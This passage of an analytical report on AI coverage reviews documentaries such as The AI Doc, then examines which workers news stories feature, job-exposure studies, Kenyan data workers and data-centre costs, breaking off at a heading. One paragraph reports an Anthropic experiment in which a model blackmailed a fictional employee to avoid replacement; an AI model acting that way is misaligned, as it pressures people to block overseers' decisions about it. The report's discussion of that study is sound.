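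Even when the film discusses jobs, it mostly leaves out workers. Silverstein quotes an interviewee on why employers might prefer AI: "They don't need to sleep. They don't need breaks. They won't join a union." The quote describes AI from the employer's point of view. After the screening at Dartmouth College, a student asked what people about to graduate could do in a job market changed by AI. Roopika Risam, who chairs the film and media department, advised them to build relationships, because that is how many people find work.

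TheWrap and Screen Daily both noted that *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), a film made by artists and shown to an audience full of them, barely covers what AI could do to artists. The producers had considered the problem. Jonathan Wang told Focus Features that he asked an AI system for a fight scene and got one starring the actor Donnie Yen, "whose likeness it had clearly stolen". According to Muldowney and Bender, a speaker in the finished film says unchallenged that AI can generate images and video "from scratch". They object that such systems work only because their makers built them from enormous collections of other people's images. The phrase "from scratch" leaves out the illustrators and photographers who might otherwise count as harmed.

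### How the film-makers reached the chief executives

In 2023, three weeks after the Oscars, the producer Ted Tremper sent more than 80 emails to leaders in the AI industry and got six replies. According to Newsday, those six people and many off-the-record conversations eventually led to the chief executives. Roher told Toronto Life that most of the executives first said no. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Musk agreed but never gave an interview.

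Screen Daily's reviewer calls the result "toothless" and complains that Roher accepts whatever he hears, whereas in *Navalny* he sometimes asked the Russian opposition leader tough questions. TheWrap's review faults the film for giving the executives' optimism equal credence without engaging with their enormous financial interest in it. TheZvi agrees that Roher "did not grill the CEOs" but thinks this was right, because Roher lacked the technical knowledge for hostile questions and a friendly conversation kept the executives talking.

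The friendly approach did draw a concession from Altman. When Roher asked him for reassurance that everything would be fine, Altman answered, "That is impossible", according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*. The audience learned more from a chief executive conceding this on camera than it would have from a polished denial. But Roher's question was still about everyone's future. An interviewer doesn't need technical knowledge to ask Altman which jobs he expects to disappear, or who should support the people who lose them, and *The Gentle Singularity* left both questions open.

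Amodei told Roher, "This train isn't going to stop", a short, memorable version of the claim of inevitability in the company leaders' essays. Some viewers resisted it. On the Dartmouth panel, the cognitive scientist David Kraemer complained of a feeling that AI "has just sort of fallen out of the sky", and the philosopher Susan Brison responded to the same mood by saying, "AI is not making us do things."

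Another documentary, Adam Bhala Lough's *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, uses an AI imitation of Altman called the "Sam Bot", because Altman would not sit for an interview. In the film, lawyers warn Lough about the legal risk. He told the Associated Press that he wasn't worried, because OpenAI had released a voice that many people thought sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying of Altman, "he did this to her". The imitation briefly puts a powerful man in the position of people whose faces and voices others copy without asking, although, unlike most of them, he has lawyers.

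### Is the film's balance false?

The Techdirt review, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes the most detailed case against the film. She accuses the film of false balance, which means presenting two views as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. As an example, she says it places Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

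The comparison of credentials is the weakest part of her case. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signatories to the 2023 statement on extinction, so the worry doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's qualifications. She is more persuasive about what the film leaves out. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy, another of the film's pessimists, has argued for a 20-year pause. Viewers hear the warnings but don't learn what these speakers would ask other people to bear to prevent the disaster.

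Weiss-Blatt also disputes three claims that Roher let pass.

In an experiment by Anthropic, an AI model blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. In the film, Roher asks whether anyone taught it to do that, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers pressed the model hard and went through hundreds of prompts to get this result. Both can be right, because a model can resort to blackmail without being trained to, even when researchers have built a situation that leaves it few other options. But "on its own" suggests something spontaneous, so the film should have described the set-up. Weiss-Blatt calls the blackmail one of the most repeated facts in reviews of the film, which makes a fictional person one of the film's best-known victims. Reviewers and reporters also changed the story as they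 passed it on. Silverstein says the AI blackmailed a chief executive, and Newsday mentions AI "blackmailing its programmers".

Leahy tells Roher that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false, and she is right that laws on discrimination, consumer protection, privacy, employment and much else already apply to AI. Leahy's comparison makes more sense if he means checks before a product goes on sale. A café needs permits and inspections before it opens, which are meant to prevent harm, while a discrimination claim seeks compensation after somebody has suffered. The film would have been more useful if Roher had asked Leahy whether he meant regulation in general or only checks before sale.

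The journalist Karen Hao warns in the film that people near data centres are "literally at risk, potentially of running out of drinking water." Weiss-Blatt replies that Hao had to correct a figure for water use in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She adds that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year while golf courses used 29 billion, and puts the data centres' share of the county's water at 0.1%. These numbers are a good answer to anyone who thinks data centres are draining Arizona, but a weaker one to Hao, who was talking about particular people, because data centres can use a tiny share of a county's water and still strain one town's wells. The error in her book doesn't settle the matter either. Roher could have asked Hao which people she had in mind.

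Other critics think the film is unbalanced in a different direction. The Dartmouth panel agreed that it amplifies hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and contracts. Muldowney and Bender say much the same, and cite Variety's report that the public relations teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed. TheZvi defends the film by arguing that those who call it propaganda "cannot agree on which angle it was trying to support".

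That defence is inadequate, because a film can give a fair hearing to two forecasts and still leave out people whom AI already affects. Weiss-Blatt objects that the film takes extinction too seriously, and Bender that it takes both extinction and utopia too seriously, at the expense of harms happening now. Tallerico and TheWrap say that Roher needed to ask more about class, wealth and work, though not that he should have dropped the talk of catastrophe. Their criticism holds whatever one believes about superintelligence. TheWrap's best example is the promise of a "post-scarcity" society in which nobody has to work. The executives who say that AI could replace people's health insurance don't explain why existing insurers would stop charging, or how people who had lost their jobs would pay.

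The film's defenders judge it by its purpose. The Reviews on Reels review of *The AI Doc* (2026) points out that the film explains language models to people who keep hearing about ChatGPT but don't know what it is, and that no film could cover everything or stay up to date. TheWrap noted that it was already too old to mention the wave of sexual images of real people that Musk's chatbot Grok had produced without their consent. Tremper told the Associated Press that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, watched the film and understood it. Kwan recalls that after a screening for high school students in Salt Lake City, a heavy user of ChatGPT said the film had made him question how he used it. These are anecdotes from people who made the film, but they fit its aim. A beginner's guide can reasonably be shallow, but what it covers in its first half hour still matters a great deal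 because beginners have nothing to compare it with.

In October 2026, Roher and Harris appeared on the American news programme Democracy Now!. The segment, *The AI Doc* (2026), introduced them by noting that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed people who study AI. Roher said, "I'm really scared". The incidents support the film's warning that companies are racing ahead without enough safeguards. They are much weaker evidence for its forecasts of extinction, and they don't address the complaint that the film gave too little time to people AI had already harmed when it came out.

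### Why Harris wants everyone to feel at risk

According to Techdirt, the film's producers said on the podcast of Harris's centre that he approached them after the release of ChatGPT, and that they chose the subject after watching his presentation *The AI Dilemma*. Kwan gave a vaguer account, in which "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" got in touch the week after the Oscars. Harris became one of the main voices in the film, which ends with his call to action and a code that sends viewers to a campaign website. On a page named after the film, *The AI Doc*, the Center for Humane Technology offers a discussion guide and seven principles for AI, and invites people to join a "Human Movement" so that ordinary people "get a seat at the table".

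Weiss-Blatt reports that the centre received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against existential risk, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about that risk. The grant went to the centre, not the film, and Newsday reports that Harris has no financial stake in the film's success. But he seems to stand halfway between the pessimists and the optimists, so viewers would probably want to know that he leads a campaign and who has paid for some of it.

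Weiss-Blatt also thinks Harris is inconsistent. In the film, Roher says he hopes AI might help his father, who is being treated for cancer, and Harris looks moved. In 2023, Harris had said he would refuse an AI that cured his own mother's cancer if the world went extinct a year later. These reactions are consistent, since anyone can want a cure and still refuse one that came with extinction. Roher's father also seems to be the only specific person in the film who might gain from AI and would have something to lose if its development stopped.

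On Democracy Now!, Harris said he hopes a shared fear can change the race. He thinks this will happen once the competitors are more afraid of "all of us losing" than of being beaten by each other. To see how this could work, suppose two companies can each race or hold back. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 0. If only one races, it wins. If both hold back, each gains 2.

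| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 10 |
| Hold back | −10 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Now suppose that each company would also lose 20 if one or both raced.

| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −20 | −10 |
| Hold back | −30 | 2 |

Holding back is now the better choice if the rival also holds back (2 rather than −10), but racing is still better if the rival races (−20 rather than −30). Fear of a shared loss therefore makes an agreement worth keeping, but doesn't make it safe to be the first to hold back. This is probably why the film's remedies begin with international coordination, and why Hassabis insists in the film that everyone, including China, would have to take part. TechRepublic lists the other remedies as corporate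 transparency, legal accountability and regulation that can adapt.

Harris therefore has a practical reason to present the losses as common to everyone. He told the Associated Press that AI "literally affects everyone, your well-being, your ability to put food on the table". A film about who gets rich and who gets laid off would show some people losing to others, and in his view the fear of that drives the race. The example supports him about the people running the race, but most viewers aren't running it. A call-centre worker can't choose to hold back, and she needs to know whether anyone will help her if her job goes. She might still lose her income even if an agreement between the two companies saved her life.

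### Films that begin with someone else

Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* premiered at the same festival. Like Roher's film, it began with an image generator. Veatch had joined a group of artists testing OpenAI's video tool Sora, and found that it produced racial stereotypes. When asked for women standing in a coffee shop, it showed them in fewer clothes with each attempt. She took her findings to OpenAI and came to believe that the company did not care, as she explains to anlen and Cizek in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*.

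Veatch then interviewed nearly 40 people over Zoom. She traces AI back through the history of statistics to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. She also follows AI forward to data workers in Kenya, who label and filter the material used to train it. ICS Film's *Sundance 2026 review* (2026) describes this hidden and mostly underpaid labour as the core of the film.

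| | *The AI Doc* | *Ghost in the Machine* |
|---|---|---|
| Central figure | An expectant father | No single person; the history of an idea |
| Shown as harmed | Everyone, especially the next generation; more briefly, workers and people abused with deepfakes | Data workers, women, people of colour, communities near data centres |
| Shown as gaining | Perhaps everyone, through medicine and abundance; AI companies, through power | AI companies and their investors |
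| Remedy | International coordination and regulation | Asking whether to use AI at all |
| Money | Three production companies, with Focus Features as US distributor | The director's own, with a small grant for archive footage |

The difference comes from the question each director starts with. Roher asks what AI will do to his family, which leads him to people who make forecasts. Veatch wants to know what an image was made from, so she finds the people who did the work, who are already there to film. When viewers aren't troubled by what AI produces, she says, "Then we back up a layer," and turns to those workers.

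Her film also has gaps. According to anlen and Cizek, the interviewees are historians, scholars, computer scientists and human rights activists. Some of the activists may have done data work, but in general this film too shows educated people explaining what happens to others. Few people in it seem to gain from AI except those who sell it, so it has no place for a patient whose illness AI detected early.

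The weakest claim in *Ghost in the Machine* is that superintelligence is a fantasy. Veatch calls the idea that a computer can think "a lie", and Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* describes every promise of general AI in the film as "just another sales pitch to investors". AI models were already making progress on unsolved problems in mathematics by the month of the premiere, as Amodei wrote then. Muldowney and Bender much prefer Veatch's film to Roher's and praise its research, though Bender was interviewed for both films and co-wrote *The AI Con*, so she is hardly neutral. The film's account of labour doesn't depend on its view of superintelligence, because a moderator in Nairobi had a bad job however capable the system she helped to train turns out to be.

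Veatch blames the lack of funding on the film's message. She says it is hard to find money for films critical of technology now that the distributors are technology companies, and that meeting the technical standards of Netflix or HBO costs at least $1 million. She thinks the AI films that do get funded conclude that the industry should carry on. *The AI Doc* only partly fits that description. It had prominent producers and a major distributor, and it treats the industry's leaders politely, but it also calls for international limits on what they do. *Ghost in the Machine* did eventually find distribution, and its website lists Amazon Prime and a PBS channel on YouTube. Veatch may still be right about which films get made, because showing a finished film costs a platform much less than funding one, but one director's experience isn't enough to settle the question.

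Company access can shape a film even more directly than money. A Rotten Tomatoes viewer who dismissed Roher's interviews as "guided PR" preferred DeepMind's "own documentary work", a description that would fit *The Thinking Game* (2024). Its director, Greg Kohs, filmed inside DeepMind over several years, following Hassabis and his colleagues as they built AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The scientists' excitement is real and their work is valuable to medicine, but a crew that spends years inside a laboratory will mostly meet people who want the project to succeed.

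Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is also set inside an AI company, but as a drama it did not need permission. Cheshire (2026) saw its first screening at the New York Film Festival in October 2026 and, in *NYFF 2026*, called it "Brilliant. And scary." The film dramatises the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, who got his job back within a week. The most prominent job loss in a major feature film about AI is therefore a chief executive's temporary dismissal.

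*Humans in the Loop* (2024), a drama by the Indian director Aranya Sahay, is closer to Veatch's interests, as is Henri Poulain's documentary *In the Belly of AI*, which is about data workers in several countries. Sahay's main character, Nehma, is an Adivasi (indigenous) woman who labels images for AI systems in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Like Roher, she is a parent worried about her child, but AI also provides the income she needs to support her family. She knows things that the systems' distant developers don't. When told to label a caterpillar as a pest, she objects because she knows that it eats only the rotten parts of the plant. Unlike the experts Roher travels to interview about what AI will do, Nehma struggles to get anyone to ask what she knows.

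## Which workers appear in stories about AI and jobs?

News about AI and work is more often about people who might lose their jobs than about people like Nehma, the data labeller in *Humans in the Loop*, who has a job because of AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, mass job loss came up in only five of the 208 American articles that Vicsek's team coded, but chief executives' forecasts have since made it a familiar subject. Researchers have seldom counted which occupations these stories feature, so the most detailed evidence comes from a study of one industry.

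### The sorters nobody quoted

Shorey and Rodriguez (2025), in *Automating Essential Work*, examined 82 American newspaper and magazine articles about automation in recycling plants, published between March 2014 and February 2024. None quoted a recycling sorter, although sorters work beside the machines and remove what the machines can't handle. The only comment on how workers felt about automation came from a start-up's vice president of engineering, who called custodians "fans" of the company's smart bins.

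City officials and plant managers made most of the promises. Technology executives joined them only when AI reached the industry, in 2017, and the coverage then became less critical. Articles about older equipment described plastic bags jamming the machines, while articles about AI contained less about failure. In 2020, the founder of a robot company said in *Forbes* that its robots sorted waste more accurately than people, a claim that a sorter could have confirmed or disputed.

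Artists were the exception. A 2023 *New York Times* article in the collection opened by mentioning sorters, whose replacement by robots had seemed "guaranteed", then turned to artists and described their efforts to resist AI and reclaim their work. Journalists also interview programmers. Clive Thompson spoke to more than 70 software developers for "Coding After Coders", a feature in the *New York Times Magazine*, according to Willison (2026), who was one of them. A long magazine feature has more sources than a local report on a recycling plant, but reporters had many chances to interview a sorter across 82 local and national articles.

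Herfurth and Maddox studied long-form coverage of the technology industry's mass layoffs in 2023 and 2024 in *Mapping the Relationship Between Journalistic Discourse, Tech Industry Layoffs, and Artificial Intelligence*. They found that journalists presented the layoffs as necessary for the industry's health and paid little attention to their disproportionate effect on women and racial minorities.

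Studies from other countries suggest that workers are often marginal in AI news. *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (Grittmann, Brink and Kann, 2025) examined 2,217 items from nine German outlets in the year after ChatGPT's release. According to Otto Brenner Stiftung's *Studie zur Berichterstattung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), events and people from technology companies dominated the coverage, while social consequences were covered superficially, often with just a keyword. The foundation belongs to a trade union, so it has an interest in the subject. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive, and urged journalists to give more space to barriers and to companies that don't use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) sorted coverage into 19 topics and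 found some discussion of job displacement, but it was not a dominant subject.

### Why an exposed job may not disappear

Studies of work use "exposure" in a narrower sense than the chance of encountering a harm. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a common definition, which counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. This definition covers what a worker could do with the technology, but not what an employer will do with the time saved.

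Suppose an office employs ten clerks at $800 a week each. Together they process 1,000 insurance claims a week, for which the office charges $10 each. AI then halves the time each claim takes. Leaving aside the price of the software, several things could happen:

| Outcome | Claims a week | Clerks | Weekly pay per clerk | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | $800 | |
| Jobs go | 1,000 | 5 | $800 | The owners, by $4,000 a week |
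| Jobs change | 1,000 | 10 | $800 | Customers, who get more help with difficult claims |
| Prices fall and work doubles | 2,000 | 10 | $800 | Customers, who pay $6 a claim, and the owners, by $2,000 a week |
| Jobs go and pay rises | 1,000 | 5 | $1,200 | The owners and the five remaining clerks, by $2,000 a week each group |

If AI cuts the time per claim to a fraction *t* of what it was, and the number of claims grows by a factor *d*, the office needs *t* × *d* times as many clerks to process them. If *t* is one half, all ten clerks keep their jobs only if the number of claims doubles or the employer finds other work for those it no longer needs. Cheaper processing doesn't cause more accidents, so the office could probably double its claims only by taking them from a rival, whose clerks might then lose their jobs. But companies might order much more software if it became cheaper. A clerk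 and a programmer with identical exposure scores could therefore have very different prospects.

The last row shows why an average can mislead here too. Pay per clerk has risen by half, and a reporter visiting the office would meet only the five people who got the rise.

The number of exposed workers also depends on how researchers score the tasks. Much of the research relies on a 2023 benchmark in which GPT-4 rated American work tasks. The benchmark gives half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software or the ability to process images. With half credit, Mouchel and colleagues count 36.2 million Americans in occupations with scores above 0.5. The figure drops to 5.5 million with no credit for such tasks and rises to 74.1 million with full credit. All three counts use the same ratings and differ only in how much weight they give to future products. Mouchel and colleagues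 point out that no data can settle what that weight should be today.

The researchers also built their own index by having seven AI models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The models could consult research abstracts and passages from more than 32,000 news articles. Business and technology outlets write far more about AI in offices than in physical work, so the researchers warn that a low score for manual jobs means a lack of documented uses and doesn't show that the work is safe.

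### Whom do the measurements single out?

Clerical workers rank near the top in most measurements of exposure to AI. For its 2025 global index, *Generative AI and jobs*, the United Nations' International Labour Organization surveyed 1,640 workers about tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and had experts discuss the results. Párraga Pérez (2025) reports in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* that about 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category. In high-income countries, that category covers 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, mainly because so many women do office work.

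*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, provides the best evidence about which workers could cope with losing their jobs. It combines the 2023 benchmark with an index of adaptive capacity based on workers' savings, age and transferable skills, and the population density of their local labour market. Of 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million were above the median in adaptive capacity, including many software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter.

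Office clerks, secretaries, receptionists and medical secretaries make up most of that last group, and about 86% of its members are women. The group makes up a larger share of the workforce in smaller places such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, than in San Jose or Seattle. Many people in these jobs have little saved, and older workers can have more trouble finding new work. In the Great Recession, workers aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

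The 37.1 million are the top quarter of workers by exposure, so about as many would be "highly exposed" however capable AI was. The size of the vulnerable group is also uncertain. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre's paper on the same index, puts it at 3.3 million, based on 300 occupations instead of 356. But in both versions, clerical and administrative workers have the most to fear. People within an occupation also differ. A 56-year-old software developer who has spent a whole career at one small company may find it harder to change jobs than the average for developers suggests.

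Manning and colleagues add that their index works best when job losses are isolated. If AI hit many related occupations at once, as Amodei expects, a lawyer would still have savings to live on, but skills that transfer to other office jobs would help much less.

News coverage of programmers and graduates reflects real trouble. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites figures showing that early-career employment in roles exposed to AI has dropped by up to 16% since generative AI spread, and job-finding rates for people aged 22 to 25 have dropped 14%. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, from The Work Forward, quotes Molly Kinder of Brookings, who said the labour market as a whole "is not on fire" but saw possible "lightning strikes" among young people in software, customer service and creative work.

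A report from Columbia SIPA (2026) cites an analysis in which American job postings for routine administrative roles had fallen by 13% since ChatGPT's release, while postings for analytical and creative roles had grown by 20%. A secretary who loses her job therefore has fewer openings in the work she could most easily move to. None of the studies of coverage described here reports how often secretaries or workers over 55 appear, so they can't show how badly the press neglects these groups. The measurements do suggest that reporters looking for the people with the most to lose should talk to clerical workers in Illinois county offices as well as employees of Seattle software companies.

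### One study, three stories

News outlets focused on different findings from the Brookings research. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) led with the 26.5 million workers, and Gizmodo also emphasised that the most exposed workers were well placed to adapt. TechRepublic's *AI Threat Is Greater in Jobs With Higher Shares of Women* led with clerical workers. The study supports all three accounts, but a receptionist who read only Route Fifty's headline could reasonably conclude that she was among the workers who could transition.

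Headlines also tend to report exposure to AI as job loss. ITPro reported the ILO's figures of 9.6% and 3.5% under the headline *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*, although its article explains that AI will transform most of these jobs, not replace them. The ILO and the UN aren't much more careful. A later ILO announcement compares exposure in occupations dominated by women with exposure in those dominated by men, then in the same sentence describes the results as "29% of women's jobs at risk compared to 16% of men's". UN News began a 2025 headline with *AI threatens one in four jobs*, then corrected this in the second half by calling transformation the real risk. Transformation can still hurt workers, for example if a secretary keeps her job but her employer no longer sees a reason to raise her pay.

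Stories about AI also commonly present job losses as totals. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* criticises the mass-unemployment story, including an old estimate that nearly half of American jobs could be lost, for not addressing which jobs will disappear, which groups will suffer and how they can adapt. TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026) reviewed 28 studies behind the headlines about job loss and found many methodological caveats and significant data gaps.

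When people have lost their jobs, reporters may be too quick to blame AI. Newport, in *The Dangers of “Vibe Reporting” About AI*, criticises an article about 16,000 layoffs at Amazon whose headline implied that AI was the cause, and which omitted almost all the relevant details. In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics judged that companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale and might be using it as cover for routine cuts (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI has become much more capable since, so the judgement may no longer hold. The worker loses the same income whatever the explanation, but a mistaken one affects who seems responsible. Readers who believe that software took the job may be less likely to ask whether managers hired too many people or shareholders wanted higher profits.

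### The people who train the systems

Data workers came to wide attention in January 2023, when *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to train a filter to recognise them. *TIME* put their take-home pay at about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered managers and other costs. OpenAI said that it took the mental health of contractors seriously and had understood that Sama offered counselling.

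Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* (2025) tells much of this story through one worker, Mophat Okinyi, whose marriage broke down after he spent months reading sexual material for the project. Okinyi and four other members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Kypraiou, Kgomo and colleagues, 2025), which aims to document working conditions that outsourcing hides.

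In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers do the research, interviewing colleagues and publishing reports, podcasts and films. DAIR's *Dataworkers Inquiry* traces the idea to a workers' inquiry that Karl Marx devised in 1880. DAIR's page describes 15 workers in Venezuela, Kenya and Syria, and the project's own site now lists 19 in six countries, including France and Germany. Unlike the recycling sorters, these workers have a chance to say publicly what their work is like.

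In *Content Moderation*, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated content for Meta in Nairobi, describes colleagues with psychological trauma, some of whom turned to drugs or harmed themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* relays testimony that employers could dock workers' pay for missing their targets, even when the material was complex and unclear. More than 200 moderators at Sama's Nairobi office lost their jobs, and 43 of them sued Sama and Meta, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They also found that Majorel, which took over the work, would not hire them. Meta has said that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions", the Centre reports, but this doesn't answer the workers' accounts of the conditions they had.

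Testimony like this is good evidence of what the harm is, but it can't show how common it is, because workers with bad experiences have more reason to take part. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) introduces a survey of pay and conditions among Kenyan data workers, which is a better way to find out. Accounts of the industry also often merge two jobs, data labelling and content moderation. Sama's workers labelled text for OpenAI and moderated posts for Meta, and the best-known accounts of trauma come from both. The jobs do overlap, because moderators' decisions also help to train automated filters, as Zeale notes.

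An exposure index would miss the harm that data workers suffer from the work of building AI, and demand for that work can grow as the technology spreads. According to ILO research carried by eTrade for all, about 41% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to generative AI, compared with only 11% in low-income ones, so Kenya may appear to have little at stake if only exposure is counted.

### Who keeps the saving?

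Recycling coverage did report who gained, usually as good news. In High Point, North Carolina, the local press followed a city plant that had long lost money. An official suggested that new sorting lines might let the plant leave seven vacant jobs unfilled, and a later article celebrated more than $100,000 saved in labour costs that year. The city's taxpayers may have shared in this saving. Other articles reported that the robot maker AMP had increased its revenue by 50% each quarter in 2020 and raised more than $100 million from investors. But in this coverage, Shorey and Rodriguez found no sorter who could say what the change meant for the people on the line.

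Politicians also tend to describe the gains without saying who will receive them. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that 37.8% of talk about opportunities concerned competitiveness and innovation, and another 34.9% concerned productivity, new jobs and relief from labour shortages. A country can become more competitive and a company more productive under every outcome in the insurance example, including the one in which half the clerks lose their jobs.

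The German trade union confederation, the DGB (2026), says more about who benefits. It argues that people who forecast the end of work often have a large financial interest in disruption, and that executives can disguise their own failures by announcing that they have introduced AI, which the business press applauds. Constant warnings that no job is safe also put pressure on employees. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* similarly argues that fear of mass unemployment helps companies that sell AI and those that gain from low wages. The DGB has its own interest, since its member unions bargain for workers. Its argument is also about who profits from a forecast, which doesn't determine whether the forecast is correct.

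A proposed remedy usually implies who is expected to lose from AI. Retraining is for people whose skills are no longer in demand, and it suits a 25-year-old programmer better than a 60-year-old secretary, who has fewer working years left to recover the cost. The DGB, Germany's largest trade union confederation, wants training for all employees, but also stronger rights for works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff within companies. The second proposal implies that workers should have a say before their employer introduces AI.

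Under a basic income, anyone who needs money to live on counts as having lost out, so nobody has to prove that AI took their job. But a clerk who had lost $800 a week would get the same payment as one whose pay had risen to $1,200. Public wealth funds like the one OpenAI proposed treat citizens as people who lack a share in the companies. Manning and colleagues suggest using measures of adaptive capacity to decide who gets help moving to new work, which would favour the clerical workers with the least to fall back on.

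Creative workers have a remedy aimed specifically at them. In the parliaments' debates, job displacement and insecure income made up 53.1% of talk about threats, but when politicians discussed regulation, the leading topic was protection for copyright, the creative sector and the media, at 36.1%. An illustrator can argue that AI companies took something she owned. A payroll clerk can't make the same argument about how she runs a payroll, because she has no copyright in it.

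None of these proposals is designed for a moderator in Nairobi. Kenya's data workers have formed organisations, including the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union. AlgorithmWatch says these groups are seeking fair pay and transparent contracts. AI companies could require both in their next contracts with outsourcing firms.

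## How are the local costs of data centres described?

AI can also impose costs on people whose jobs it doesn't affect. A data centre is a building full of computers that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI models. Pew Research Center (2026) counts more than 3,000 in operation in the United States and more than 1,500 in development. Two-thirds of the new ones will be built in rural areas, according to Pew figures in The Daily Yonder's *The Yonder Report* (2026).

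### How the costs reach a household

Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove day and night. Many data centres use cooling towers, which spray warm water through moving air so that some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The main alternative, described in *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), is dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes. They need very little water but have usually needed more electricity. An operator that promises to save water may therefore shift part of the burden to the power grid, though newer chips that can run hot may ease this trade-off.

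Residents can pay in several ways:

- **Electricity bills.** A utility may build power stations and lines for a data centre, and regulators decide how much of the cost other customers share.
- **Water bills.** A town may need bigger pipes and treatment works to supply the building on the hottest day of the year.
- **Public budgets.** A tax exemption means the building contributes less to schools and roads than an ordinary business of the same value.
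- **Health.** Gas turbines that power a data centre pollute the air nearby.

Noise and lost farmland don't appear on any bill.

### Investment news and neighbourhood news

Masanet reports that English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water rose from about 8,000 in 2021 to more than 24,000 in 2025, and passed 50,000 in the first half of 2026. INK (2026), a public relations firm that works with technology and energy companies, found that local coverage of data centres grew by 186% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and that the negative share rose by more than ten percentage points. An earlier INK report had rated 80 to 90% of coverage neutral or positive. INK sells advice on negative coverage, so it has a reason to make the problem look urgent. A story rated neutral can also describe a $10 billion investment without mentioning the people who live next to it.

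News outlets in Indianapolis cover different aspects of the subject. In a column for Mirror Indy, Tracey Compton, who reviews the city's media for the Poynter Institute, writes that the *Indianapolis Business Journal* covers what data centres mean for business and the city's economic prospects. Mirror Indy, a non-profit newsroom, mostly reports on how they will affect people living nearby. Some of the campaigners Compton interviewed praised this coverage but wanted to know more about money, including politicians' financial links with developers and the risks in one start-up's business model. A business newspaper is well placed to investigate those questions, but most of its readers are not the people asking them.

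National outlets can portray the country, rather than local residents, as the potential victim. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* reports that the channel acknowledged concerns about bills, water and land, but increasingly presented local opposition as a danger to America in an AI race. The channel also aired claims that Chinese money might be behind a backlash in Utah, while admitting that nobody had independently verified them. Media Matters is a progressive watchdog that mainly criticises conservative media, so its account of Fox needs some caution.

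The same organisation collected local stories after President Trump announced in February 2026 that technology companies would provide their own power. Berger argues in *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers* that residents worry about much more than electricity prices. In Hilliard, Ohio, they objected to a gas-powered fuel cell system near an elementary school. In Augusta Township, Michigan, they feared noise, light and the loss of a rural landscape. Berger chose these stories to argue against Trump's pledge and did not count how often such stories appear, so they show the range of local complaints but not which are most common.

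The most serious story concerns air pollution. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, reported that gas turbines planned for xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis could raise fine-particle pollution in some communities by 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre. If the effect is proportional to the increase in pollution, the study of mostly elderly Americans described earlier implies that mortality rates would rise by about 0.7% overall and 1.7% among Black people. No single family could detect such a rise, and a reporter could not identify who had died because of it.

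### Deals that local reporters missed

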